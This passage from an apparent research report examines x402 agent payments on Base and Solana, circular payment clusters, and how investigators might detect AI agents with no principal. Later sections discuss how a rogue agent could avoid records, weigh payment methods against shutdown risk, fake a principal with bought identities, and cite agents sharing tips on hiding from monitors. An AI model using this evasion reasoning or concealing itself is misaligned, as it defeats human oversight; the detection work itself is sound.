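Ling and colleagues next looked for wallets under linked control. They clustered wallets that had all been funded by a single wallet, if that wallet had funded very few others. They also linked wallets whose addresses had matching endings that were too unlikely to be chance. They did not treat funding from the same exchange as a link, because exchanges and other large services fund wallets for thousands of unrelated customers. They then sorted every payment on Base into three classes.

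| Class | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money stayed within a completely closed cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

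Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. Four closed clusters of wallets made up the rest of the provable loops. Their receiving wallets handled $779,489, and none of it reached anyone outside the clusters.

The largest internal cluster centres on a wallet advertised by a payment service called lnpay. A funding wallet gave 337 other wallets 50 or 40 USDC each. Those 337 wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's receiving wallet, or about 94,000 each, and none to an outside seller. The payments averaged 1.3 cents and totalled $415,765. The receiving wallet then sent $408,848 of this, or 98.34%, back to the funding wallet.

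Only $6,917 was left, about 0.02 cents per payment. Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious because that remainder went outside the cluster. Anyone who looked only at the payments would have seen a popular service with 337 busy customers and 23% of all x402 payments on Base.

The researchers do not accuse lnpay or anyone else of fraud. A company that manages wallets for its customers might record their real purchases by moving its own money this way, and the blockchain can't show whether a customer received anything. But the payments are not evidence of trade between independent parties.

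Circular payments cost the wallet controller little, because the facilitator pays the network fee and nearly all the money comes back. They can be worth making because public rankings of x402 services use the number of completed payments, and the promoters of some tokens also cite payment counts. Ling and colleagues estimated the total fees for all payments in their Base count at about $356,000, within a range of $96,000 to $554,000.

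The growth in payments also came from fewer wallets, each paying more often. The number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while the average number of monthly payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832.

It is very uncertain how much of the $44.1 million was independent trade. The upper bound is $20,258,746, because the rest is provably fictitious. The lower bound is $187,861, the amount that services in the Bazaar, Coinbase's public catalogue, received in unattributed payments. Many real sellers may be missing from the catalogue, and some catalogue customers may have undiscovered links to the sellers.

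The internal class depends most on the researchers' judgement. Fictitious and internal payments together make up 84.98% of the total, but this would fall to 72.38% if the researchers set aside every cluster for which shared funding was the only evidence, or to 61.90% if they instead set aside the lnpay cluster. Most x402 payments on Base therefore appear to be circular or internal in either case, although the exact share could change considerably.

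### Why the usual signs of fraud fail

Investigators of fake trading on cryptocurrency exchanges look for machine-like regularity, identical amounts and accounts funded from a common source. Ling and colleagues explain why honest agents have all of these features. Agents are automated, so they may well make thousands of payments a night. They also often buy at fixed prices. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges one cent for each query to its web-scraping service. Every agent that uses Firecrawl will therefore make identical one-cent payments.

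It is also normal for agents to share a funding source, since a wallet company may top up all its customers' agents from one account. x402 payments lack the competing bids and market prices that investigators of exchange fraud use to spot trades that make no commercial sense.

Ling and colleagues found one test that still works, which is to trace where the money goes after the sale. A seller has no ordinary reason to send its revenue back to the wallet that funded its customers. This test detects circular payments like lnpay's, but it can't show whether an AI agent or a script made a payment.

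Human reviewers could not classify every wallet either. Seven people each examined summaries of 500 paying wallets, including how much each wallet spent, how many recipients it paid and on how many days. By majority, they judged 280 to be manufactured activity and 158 to be independent demand, and they could not decide on 62. Their agreement score was 0.651, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

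Models trained on those judgements classed 87.82% of the 457,400 paying wallets in the unattributed group as manufactured. Ling and colleagues kept this result out of their main figures. The judges may have mistaken honest agents for fake customers because both behave like machines, and the models trained on their answers would repeat the mistake.

### Testing for a daily rhythm

People sleep, so payments that depend on people tend to rise and fall over the day. Ling and colleagues gave each wallet a score for how strongly its payments followed a 24-hour cycle. In its standard form, the score is

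$$A = \frac{2}{N}\left|\sum_{h=0}^{23} n_h\, e^{2\pi i h/24}\right|$$

where $n_h$ is the number of payments the wallet made in hour $h$ of the day, and $N$ is the total. The formula treats each payment as an arrow pointing to its hour on a 24-hour clock face, and adds the arrows together. If the payments are spread evenly, the arrows cancel out and the score is 0. If they all fall in the same hour, the score is 2. The wallet's time zone makes no difference, because a change of zone turns all the arrows by the same angle.

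The median score was 0.79 for wallets that bought from catalogue services with no known cluster, 0.12 for wallets in the internal clusters, and 0.08 for wallets that made fictitious payments. If a wallet's activity followed a smooth daily wave, a score of 0.79 would mean that it paid at 1.79 times its average rate at the busiest time of day and 0.21 times at the quietest. A score of 0.08 would mean 1.08 times at the busiest and 0.92 times at the quietest.

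The groups' scores overlapped considerably. A randomly chosen catalogue customer would score higher than a randomly chosen fictitious payer 85% of the time, and higher than a randomly chosen wallet from an internal cluster 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 7% of the wallets in the internal clusters scored above 1.5, which is nearly twice the median for catalogue customers.

The test also works less well on short histories. Ling and colleagues scored only wallets with at least 50 payments, which would exclude an agent that pays a hosting bill once a month. A script that made 50 payments in a few minutes and then stopped would score close to 2, and so would a script that ran at noon every day. Among wallets active for at least a week, the median active span was 16 days for catalogue customers and 220 days for the fictitious payers, so short bursts of activity may explain part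 of the difference in scores.

Even a perfect version of the test would show only whether payments follow a daily pattern. A script that an office worker starts every morning would follow one, while an AI agent on a long research task might not. A rogue agent has no user whose schedule it must follow, so it could easily score near zero and look like part of a circular-payment scheme. Its payments would follow a daily pattern if it sold to people in one part of the world and made purchases as their orders arrived.

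A short-lived wallet isn't suspicious either. Nearly 73% of all paying wallets in the study were active on only one day, compared with about 2% of wallets in the fictitious and internal groups. The controllers of circular payments used their wallets for much longer than most payers did.

### How much of the trade looks agentic

Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the share of x402 spending that comes from AI agents in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study from the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs. The study covers Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025, and found that known facilitators had submitted 198.9 million payments worth about $52.7 million.

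Hodge first applied three screens to remove payments that were unlikely to be commerce. In order, they removed wallets paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. About half the money, $25.62 million, remained.

The screens count wallets, not the people or companies behind them. As Hodge describes the screens, they would not exclude the lnpay cluster, because its receiving wallet has 337 buyers, but they could exclude an honest new service with nine buyers.

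Hodge then applied two tests to the payers. Under the permissive test, a wallet counted as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, the payments averaged under a dollar, and the amounts varied. Under the strict test, the wallet also had to keep up that pattern for months and either have an entry in an ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller.

| Test | Share of the $25.62 million | Approximate value |
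|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7.5% | $1.92 million |
| Strict | 0.6% | $154,000 |

The two percentages come from different definitions of an agent rather than a statistical margin of error, so the true share could be outside the range between them. The requirement that amounts vary excludes a large part of the traffic. It rests on the assumption that an agent explores different services while a script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge points out that many agents may have a single purpose and pay for one service over and over. The test would mistake such an agent, for example one that used only Firecrawl, for a script.

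The tests can also misclassify a simple script as an AI agent. A script would pay varying amounts if it used a service that charges by the length of its answers. It could also buy from two sellers, or its owner could list it in an ERC-8004 registry, which is open to anyone. Passing the strict test is better evidence that software is long-running and has more than one supplier than that it uses artificial intelligence.

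### One wallet and three possible answers

A wallet on Base shows how much the result depends on the method. Bitquery, a company that indexes blockchain data, describes the wallet in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). It made 13.2 million payments in the 52 days to early September, about three a second, day and night, at 183,820 different prices averaging roughly 0.7 cents. All the money went to one address, which sent only six payments in that time.

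Bitquery counts the wallet in its total for agents because the payments are very small and nobody approves them individually. But it acknowledges that a blockchain doesn't record whether an AI controls a wallet.

TRM's screens would remove these payments because the seller had only one buyer, even though the small, varied amounts fit the permissive test. Ling and colleagues' method would find no loop unless the recipient sent the money back. The method would leave the payments unattributed unless a shared source of funds linked the two wallets.

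The prices could vary because an AI model provider was charging by the length of each answer, because a company was passing many customers' purchases through one wallet, or because a program was choosing amounts at random. The seller would know what it had delivered, if anything, but the public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why the published totals differ

The most widely reported figures in late 2026 came from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company. It counted 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026 (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*), up from about 1,500 in mid-2025 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

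Chainalysis also found that the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, compared with roughly 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón interprets this as developers funding agents for continuing work.

That may be right, but circular payments could produce the same pattern. Someone who creates hundreds of wallets with a program can fund them and start spending within minutes. In one of Ling and colleagues' clusters, the receiving wallet funded a payer and got money back 16 seconds later. Fast spending and frequent deposits are therefore only weak evidence of real customers, though they are good evidence of automation.

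Visa, using data from Artemis, counts 109.6 million x402 payments worth about $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026. These totals exclude payments that Artemis identified as tests or wash trading, in which one party trades with itself to inflate the figures.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Signed authorisations from listed facilitators |
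| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | All payments through known facilitators |
| Chainalysis, as reported by Grigera Naón | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | Not given | Not given |
| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Excludes identified wash trading and tests |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Every signed USDC authorisation |

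The Chainalysis and Ling totals for Base are close, but they can't measure the same thing. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments through 23 June, and the wallet that Bitquery describes made 13.2 million more by early September. If Chainalysis had used the same counting rule and included that wallet, its later total should have been around 150 million or higher. Chainalysis probably left out some facilitators or some kinds of payment.

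Visa's adjusted total excludes much of the money in the other counts but surprisingly few of the payments. Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base and 49.5 million payments of all kinds on Solana, and TRM's total implies at most about 13 million on Polygon. These add up to at most about 83 million, well short of Visa's 109.6 million. Artemis must therefore have kept many payments that Ling and colleagues consider internal to a cluster.

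Bitquery's $2.59 billion is so large because businesses unrelated to x402 also use signed authorisations. One contract for moving USDC between blockchains, on the Arbitrum blockchain, accounts for 88% of the money. Bitquery found that Base and Polygon had 98% of the payments but under 7% of the value. On those two blockchains, two repeating flows made up 83% of the payments it attributed to agents, and one of those flows involved the wallet with 183,820 prices. Without the two flows, about 2.2 million payments a month remained across four blockchains.

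On Solana, the choice of method can reverse the conclusion. Ling and colleagues counted payments through 15 listed facilitators and found that one recipient received 64.52% of them. Bitquery counted every payment of a cent or less for which someone other than the payer had paid the network fee. In its one-day sample from August, no recipient received more than 5.4% of the payments, and Bitquery concluded that Solana looked more like a real market than the other blockchains did. But its method also counts spam, and the two studies cover different dates.

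Estimates of agent payments differ for reasons beyond the dates and blockchains they cover. ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* compares two figures for 5 February to 7 March 2026. Bloomberg had reported $24 million in agent payments, using statistics from x402.org, while Allium's data showed about $3 million. According to Bloomingbit's *a16z*, Allium's figure fell to $1.6 million after a filter removed wash trading.

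### What this means for finding a rogue agent

An investigator can't use these methods to list AI agents and then check which have a principal. The 457,400 unattributed paying wallets on Base are a possible starting point, but they belong to an unknown mixture of people, scripts and agents. Discarding every wallet the models class as manufactured would leave nearly 56,000, but the discarded wallets might include a rogue agent's.

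Several of the filters are likely to discard the wallets an investigator is looking for. A rogue agent that paid the same host $20 every month would fail TRM's permissive test both because its payments were over a dollar and because they did not vary. It would also have too few payments for a rhythm score. If it bought from a small seller with fewer than ten customers, TRM's screens would remove the purchase before anyone tested the buyer.

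An agent that made copies of itself could look even more like a circular-payment scheme. It might fund each copy's wallet from a central wallet and collect the copies' earnings there. Ling and colleagues' method would link those wallets through their common funder and classify the payments between them as internal. That makes sense for measuring adoption, but someone looking for rogue agents should examine these clusters of wallets instead of discarding them.

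The payments that leave a cluster are the most useful to examine, since even a group of copies has to buy computing power from someone unless it steals it. These payments are also far fewer. One large cluster, which Ling and colleagues connect with a service called t54, made 29.5 million payments, of which only 272,779 went outside. An investigator could check whether any went to a hosting company or a model provider, though the purchase alone would prove little because ordinary customers buy these things too. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Chainalysis report, lists access to AI models as the largest category of x402 spending.

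A wallet that bought from several unrelated sellers would be more distinctive. Ling and colleagues compared the customers of the 40 largest recipients on Base and found that the typical pair of recipients had no paying wallets in common. An agent that bought server time, model access and data from three different companies would therefore stand out, though many legitimate agents would have the same pattern. The agent could also buy everything through one intermediary. The blockchain would then show a single recipient, and only the intermediary and the sellers would know what the agent had bought. Hodge found that spending on AI services in mid-2026 was passing through an intermediary of this kind, a payment router that forwards agents' payments to sellers.

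Ordinary payment monitoring may not help much either. Hodge notes that x402 payments are too small to trigger most value-based alerts and frequent enough to exceed most limits on the number of payments. A company that lowered its value threshold would get alerts about nearly every x402 customer. If it raised its frequency limit to allow normal x402 traffic, it would be unlikely to notice a rogue agent making a few purchases a day.

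## Finding an agent that nobody answers for

Suppose an investigator has a list of wallets that probably belong to AI agents and wants to know which have no principal. A missing name proves little by itself, so the case for a rogue agent gets stronger only as the investigator checks more possible sources of a name and finds none.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes three ways an AI system can lose its connection to an owner. The owner may lose custody of a system that contains nothing to identify them. One system may create another and leave out any sign of its origin. Or somebody may deliberately release an untraceable system that pays for its own upkeep from an anonymous cryptocurrency address. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) adds that the owner may die or lose the keys. Depending on the case, a search would therefore end at a former owner, another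 agent's wallet, an anonymous address, or a record of the owner's death.

### From a wallet to a name

Anyone can begin the search, because the blockchain lists every deposit a wallet has received. The investigator looks up the address that sent the first deposit, then the address that funded that one, and continues until the trail reaches a business with customer records. On Base, a wallet normally needs a little of the network's own currency to pay fees before it can send anything, so the deposit that supplied it is a convenient place to start. An x402 buyer may never receive such a deposit, since the facilitator pays the fee. The buyer's first deposit could instead be a customer's payment for work, which would lead to the customer rather than to whoever started the agent.

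Public records often trace funds only as far as an exchange. The three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 got their first funds from Binance and Gate, and Ling and colleagues could not use blockchain data to identify the customers who made those withdrawals. Only the exchange can look up who requested a withdrawal and, if it ran KYC checks, what name that customer gave.

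Other trails lead to a single large funder. On Solana, one address supplied the first funds for about 128,500 of the 227,133 paying wallets (56.59%). If that address belongs to a company that provides wallets, the company might be able to account for all of them. It makes sense to identify the funder before investigating individual wallets.

A wallet provider may know more than an exchange, because it deals with the agent's user directly. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agents that transact* describes Amazon's AgentCore Payments, in which a developer connects an agent to a wallet from Coinbase or from Stripe's Privy service. The user funds the wallet with stablecoins or a debit card and must authorise the agent before it can spend, which it does over x402. The wallet looks like any other on the blockchain, but Amazon has the developer's account, the wallet provider has the user's authorisation, and a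 bank has the cardholder's name if the user funded the wallet by card.

Searching for a registered identity is quick but usually unproductive. Anyone can look up a wallet in the ERC-8004 registries, but Hodge notes that most participants make no ownership claim there and that nobody verifies the claims that exist. Xiong and colleagues explain that the registry clears an agent's payment wallet when the entry is transferred, so a search of current entries can miss an old match that is still recorded in the blockchain's history. AP2 mandates have no public list, so the investigator would have to ask a credential provider or a seller whether the agent had presented one, and x402 does not require agents to present one.

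The seller's records of the goods and the IP address can point to a cloud host or a model vendor, but somebody then has to match them with that company's records. *Who Owns This Agent?* illustrates the difficulty with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but its own records did not show whose agent was responsible. It found out only when its investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI. A payment's time and transaction hash would make that connection easier by showing the vendor which request to look for. But a vendor that sells model access over x402 without accounts might find only the wallet address that the investigator already had.

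| Step | Who can do it | What it can produce | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace deposits backwards | Anyone | The address of a funder | Exchanges and other services that pool customers' money |
| Match the wallet or withdrawal to a customer | The exchange or wallet provider | A name, if it ran KYC checks | Keys the agent made itself; stolen or borrowed identities |
| Search the ERC-8004 registries | Anyone | The address of the entry's owner | Missing entries and unverified claims |
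| Look for a mandate | The credential provider or seller | The account or company that approved the spending | Purchases made without a mandate |
| Look up the purchase | The seller, then the cloud host or model vendor | The goods, an IP address, perhaps a customer account | Sales without accounts; deleted logs |
| Contact the named person | The investigator or the company holding the name | Confirmation that somebody answers for the agent | A person who has died, denies involvement or cannot be reached |

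The last step is to ask the named person about the agent, because a name from an old record may belong to someone who no longer controls it. Hu and Fangting point out that nothing on the blockchain records the loss of a principal, and the wallet keeps making payments. The search ends if the person replies that the agent is theirs and working as intended. A reply that they thought they had switched it off is about the best evidence of a rogue agent that this method can produce.

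According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, financial trails and legal process. But every case requires several organisations to search their records. Nobody could do this for hundreds of thousands of wallets, so investigators need some way to choose which ones to investigate.

### Possible marks of a rogue population

An agent that supports itself and makes copies should leave certain patterns in payment records. All of them have ordinary explanations too.

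| Possible mark | Why a rogue agent might show it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The wallet lives on money it has earned | No principal tops it up | A successful service covers its own costs |
| It buys computing power and model access | It needs both to keep running | Most AI businesses buy the same things |
| Old wallets fund new ones | It is paying to start copies | A company funds many agents from one treasury |
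| It keeps spending after its owner's account closes | Nobody remains to stop it | The owner changed exchanges, or sold the agent |

Wallets that both earn and spend are common. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying and 116,781 receiving wallets on Base, but only 536,690 separate addresses, so about 72,000 addresses must have done both. Payments within a group can also make its wallets look like busy sellers. The 337 wallets that paid lnpay had received $1,261,430 through x402, all but $314 of it from other wallets in the same group.

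Shared funding is no more distinctive, since wallet companies also provide it for their customers' agents. Money may also flow the other way. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes untraceable offspring that collect payments for their services and secretly pass the money to the parent. These transfers would resemble a company's branches sending it their revenue.

Spending that continues after the owner's account is closed comes closest to the definition of a rogue agent, because the other three marks concern how an agent gets and uses its money, not whether anybody permits it to run. It is also the hardest to observe, because the exchange that closed the account has little reason to follow the wallets its former customer funded, and outsiders who can follow the wallets don't know about the account.

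Several marks together are weaker evidence than they seem, because one innocent explanation can account for all of them. A company that runs a hundred agents from one treasury will also buy model access for them, and some may earn enough to cover their costs, so those agents would show three marks. Spore.fun, which Hu and Fangting cite, is a more extreme example. People set it up deliberately as an experiment, and since 2024 its agents have held their own wallets, launched tokens to pay their costs and bred successors.

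Experience with searching for unusual behaviour more widely is also discouraging. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how to detect AI systems outside human control using public information, and draws on interviews with 14 specialists. It lists wallet activity "inconsistent with known human patterns" as a possible indicator. But a security engineer who had spent years trying to flag anomalous server and browser behaviour automatically said in an interview, "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better, but nobody can yet write such a description for a rogue agent because there is no confirmed case of full escape. Another interviewee warned that analysts tend to read too much into blockchain records, and the paper concludes that agents' financial traces need a separate study.

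### A base-rate example

Even a good test will mostly flag innocent wallets if rogue agents are rare. The base rate, the share of rogue agents in the population before any test, has a large effect on what a flag is worth. Suppose there are $N$ wallets, of which $r$ are rogue. A test catches a share $s$ of the rogue wallets and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. The share of flags that are correct is

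$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(N-r)}$$

Suppose 50 of the 491,587 paying wallets on Base are rogue and the test catches 90% of those 50. The 50 is invented, and the true number may be zero.

| False-alarm rate | Rogue wallets caught | Innocent wallets flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 4,915 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 492 | 8.4% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 49 | 48% |

If tracing one wallet took a working day, 20 investigators would need about a year to check the 4,960 flags in the top row. One investigator could check the 94 flags in the bottom row in less than five months, and about half of those flags would be correct.

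Existing methods fall far short of the accuracy in the bottom row. Judging by their accuracy figures, Ling and colleagues' models misclassified between 19% and 27% of the wallets that human judges had considered independent customers. Those models were built for a different task, detecting manufactured payments, but a 19% error rate in this one would mean more than 90,000 false alarms.

It would also be difficult to show that a test had reached a false positive rate of 0.01%. Even if the test made no mistakes, a researcher would have to run it on about 30,000 wallets known to be innocent to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Ling and colleagues had 438 wallets with a clear label of any kind. The 90% catch rate is even harder to establish without a confirmed rogue agent, although researchers could set up supervised agents that earn and spend the way a rogue agent would and see how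 many the test finds.

A second check can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose a check of sellers' records also catches 90% of the rogue wallets passed on to it and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of the 4,960 wallets from the first test, about 90 would remain, and 45% of them would be rogue. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the first test flagged thousands of wallets because one company funds them all, and the second looked for purchases of model access, both would flag most of that company's wallets.

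### Know your agent

Removing wallets with a known principal before testing would also improve the odds. If 90% of the wallets in the example had one, and all the rogue wallets were among the rest, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 490 innocent wallets instead of 4,915. Several companies and researchers have proposed checks that could show which wallets have a known principal, called "know your agent" (KYA) after KYC.

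*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes KYA as customer due diligence for agents. When a business deals with an agent, it should be able to verify the agent's identity, which principal the agent acts for, and what the principal has authorised. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) sets out five checks, which include identifying the legal person who is ultimately responsible for the agent and who can pause it or reverse its actions when something goes wrong. It also calls for continued monitoring, because an agent may change its tools or model after passing the checks.

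KYAPay would attach this information to a payment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the agent's owner goes through identity checks, and the agent receives a signed token that combines the verified claims with payment details. A seller that has never dealt with the agent can then register it and accept its payment in one step. An investigator would find a verified identity beside the payment in the seller's records.

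World and Coinbase launched AgentKit in March 2026. According to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*, it combines x402 with World ID, a credential meant to show that its holder is a unique human. An investigator could use World ID to lower the priority of wallets with a person behind them, but it does not give the seller a name, so the investigator would still have nobody to contact if one of those agents caused trouble.

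*KYA* (2026) presents open-source software with a feature called Know Your Principal, which scores people, AI agents and automated accounts in a single system. A company could use it to keep track of its own agents, but it would be less useful to an outsider who has only a wallet address.

These schemes don't yet work with one another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that agent platforms issue their own identifiers in their own formats, though the US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *building the agentic economy* argues that centralised systems fail when an agent moves between services that share no identity provider. A payment without one scheme's credential may therefore come from an agent registered under another.

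A rogue agent could also acquire a principal in name only. Hu and Fangting explore this in a design fiction written as a draft blockchain standard from 2035, which requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. In their scenario, an agent satisfies the rule by buying identity credentials on a grey market, hiring people to pass the biometric checks, and naming its own wallet as heir. The registry then lists a verified owner whom nobody can meet. The scenario is fictional, but agents can already hire people, and people have long sold false identities. KYA would therefore help most in clearing honest agents, because a valid credential would be weaker evidence about an agent with a strong reason to obtain one.

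### One server and the monthly totals

A rogue population might also show up in total spending before anyone has identified a single agent, depending on what each agent buys. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees said a frontier-level model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the processors it runs on, and that some designs need 72 or more. An agent that rented one eight-GPU server at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour would pay $11,520 for 30 days.

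Prices for Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, were higher than that in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives both an index of completed rentals and a median of advertised prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median for the newest chips. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's price for reserved blocks of time.

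| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for 30 days | Share of screened x402 commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.00 | $11,500 | 0.7% |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $15,800 | 1.0% |
| H100, advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | $20,300 | 1.3% |
| Newest chips, advertised median, November 2026 | $5.45 | $31,400 | 2.0% |
| H100, Amazon reserved block, October 2026 | $5.97 | $34,400 | 2.1% |

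The last column compares each bill with the $25.62 million, or about $1.6 million a month, that remained after Hodge screened out payments unlikely to be commerce. A price of $2 is low for an H100 but not for every server an agent might rent, because older chips are still cheap. Sarı's median for a group that includes both the H100 and the older A100 was $1.60.

Even the cheapest bill in the table exceeds the $5,000 to $11,000 a month that Hodge estimates all likely agents move over x402. That range probably describes wallets that passed the strict test, whose $154,000 total is about $9,600 a month. The permissive test gives about $120,000 a month. Hodge's tests would probably leave a self-hosted rogue agent's server bill out of both figures, as they would a regular $20 hosting payment, even though that bill could double the smaller figure. If the agent paid by the minute at the completed-rental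 price, each payment would be about 37 cents, which is small enough to pass, but the payments would still be identical.

An agent that used a vendor's model would spend less than one that rented an H100 server. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, costing about $75. That is $2,250 a month, or 0.14% of average monthly screened commerce. Doubling that average would take roughly 700 such agents or 100 rented H100 servers.

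A smaller rise could easily go unnoticed among the usual swings. Ling and colleagues found that one payer and one recipient added about 395,000 payments to the daily count on Base when they began trading on 9 June 2026. Ten rogue agents with a server each would add about 10% to average monthly spending, which an analyst could reasonably attribute to one new customer.

The same purchases would be much easier to see in a seller's income. Of the 624 addresses in Coinbase's catalogue that had ever received a payment, half had earned less than $4 in total, and only 97 had earned $100 or more. A host that took $15,800 a month from one wallet would soon be among the catalogue's highest earners. A payment router could hide that income from outsiders, but not from the host.

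Rogue agents would therefore have to number in the hundreds, and pay over x402, before they clearly changed the totals. A handful would appear only in the records of particular wallets, hosts and model vendors. Even if spending on servers suddenly doubled, the totals would not show whether the buyers were rogue agents or customers of a popular new company. An investigator would have to ask the hosts who had opened the accounts.

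## Whether rogue agents would avoid these systems

An investigator can trace an agent only if it appears in somebody's records. A rogue agent that expected people to look for it would have a reason to avoid leaving such records, and if most rogue agents did so, even an excellent test of x402 wallets would find very few of them. No escape has been confirmed, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from criminals' use of cryptocurrency, tests of AI models, and incidents in 2026 in which agents spent money or used accounts without permission.

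### The argument for avoidance

Nobody has to register an agent. Most x402 participants make no ownership claim in a public registry, most web requests are unsigned, and an agent can shop without an AP2 mandate, so an unregistered rogue agent looks like many other visitors. Registering would give it a lasting identifier that linked its visits and purchases, and the main benefit would be access to sellers that require identification.

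It has less choice about paying, since hosts and model vendors want money. But they took cards long before 2025, and the older methods still work. An agent comparing several ways to pay could work out a total cost for each:

$$C + pL$$

$C$ is the price and effort of paying that way, $p$ is the chance that the resulting records lead somebody to shut the agent down, and $L$ is what the agent would lose by being shut down. Suppose an agent valued its continued operation at $10,000. A payment method that added 0.1 percentage points to its monthly risk of being shut down would have to save it $10 a month to be worth using. An agent with a long-term goal might put $L$ far higher, so that even a very small added risk would lead it to pay another way.

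This argument assumes that the agent knows which records exist, wants to avoid a shutdown, and can use a less visible alternative. Any of these assumptions could be false.

### Why an agent might use them anyway

A rogue agent may have little reason to avoid x402, because a buyer needs only a wallet. This is deliberate. The protocol's code repository, Coinbase's *x402*, lists being "permissionless" among its technical goals. Investigators can't yet distinguish a rogue agent's wallet from hundreds of thousands of others, so $p$ is probably small for now, but it could grow. The blockchain keeps every payment indefinitely, so a careful agent would have to consider the methods investigators might have in five years as well as their current ones.

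x402 also takes very little effort. The developer documentation for Base shows how to add payment skills to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex with a single command, after which the tool handles purchases automatically. Opening a bank account takes much more work and usually requires identity documents. The convenient tools can leave extra records too. One wallet service in Base's instructions, Sponge, requires an API key with every call, so Sponge can link all the purchases made with one key. An agent that took the easiest route could therefore leave more evidence than one that wrote its own payment software.

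An agent also has to use whatever money its suppliers accept. Hodge found that nearly every x402 seller in the catalogue asks for USDC, so an agent that avoided USDC because Circle can freeze it could buy from few of them.

Some sellers may start to serve only identified buyers, which would make it harder for agents to stay unregistered. Base already lets agents register and sign in, but they can pay without doing so. If the large cloud hosts and model vendors required buyers to register, a rogue agent would have to use a false or borrowed identity, buy from smaller suppliers, or steal what it needed. Registration would then improve the records of honest agents but push rogue agents towards places with poorer records.

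An agent that considers hiding may also be careless about it. Fortune (2026) described how OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and concealing their behaviour from human monitors. Yet roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and the agents tried to hide from the wiki's moderators only after the moderators began deleting pages in June.

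These agents had a principal, because they were running in OpenAI's tests, and a message board is free to use. Still, the case suggests that an agent that can discuss concealment will not necessarily practise it consistently, and that its behaviour before anyone responds to it may be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

Finally, an agent can pass as an ordinary customer. Many commercial agents don't identify themselves to websites, and businesses pay hosting bills from unnamed wallets. A rogue agent that did the same would appear in the records in full, but nobody would have a reason to look it up. An investigator with a better test could find that agent later, but no test of x402 payments could find an agent that never made one.

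### Four ways to get resources

An agent that needs computing power can pay for it openly, use a person's account, pay by some other means, or take it. Each option leaves evidence with different people.

| How the agent gets resources | What an observer could find | Who would find it first | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays openly from its own wallet | Public transfers, and the seller's log of each request | Anyone reading the blockchain, or the seller | The wallet looks like any other customer's |
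| It acts through a person's account | Valid payments in that person's name | The account holder, on seeing the bill | The records point to the wrong party |
| It uses another means of payment | Records at a different company, or public transfers without the x402 details | The seller or the other payment company | Operators of the new systems see nothing and may conclude that there is nothing to see |
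| It takes resources without paying | Unexplained use of machines or accounts, or missing funds | The victim's security staff | No purchase exists to search for |

### Agents that pay openly

Some developers build agents to live by the first method. One example is Sigil Wen's open-source agent, Automaton. Wen writes in its documentation that it is self-improving, self-replicating and sovereign, with "No human operator required", and that an automaton stops existing if it cannot pay. COAI Research's *Position*, an outside analysis, calls it a "provocative claim" that such an agent can earn its own existence without a human.

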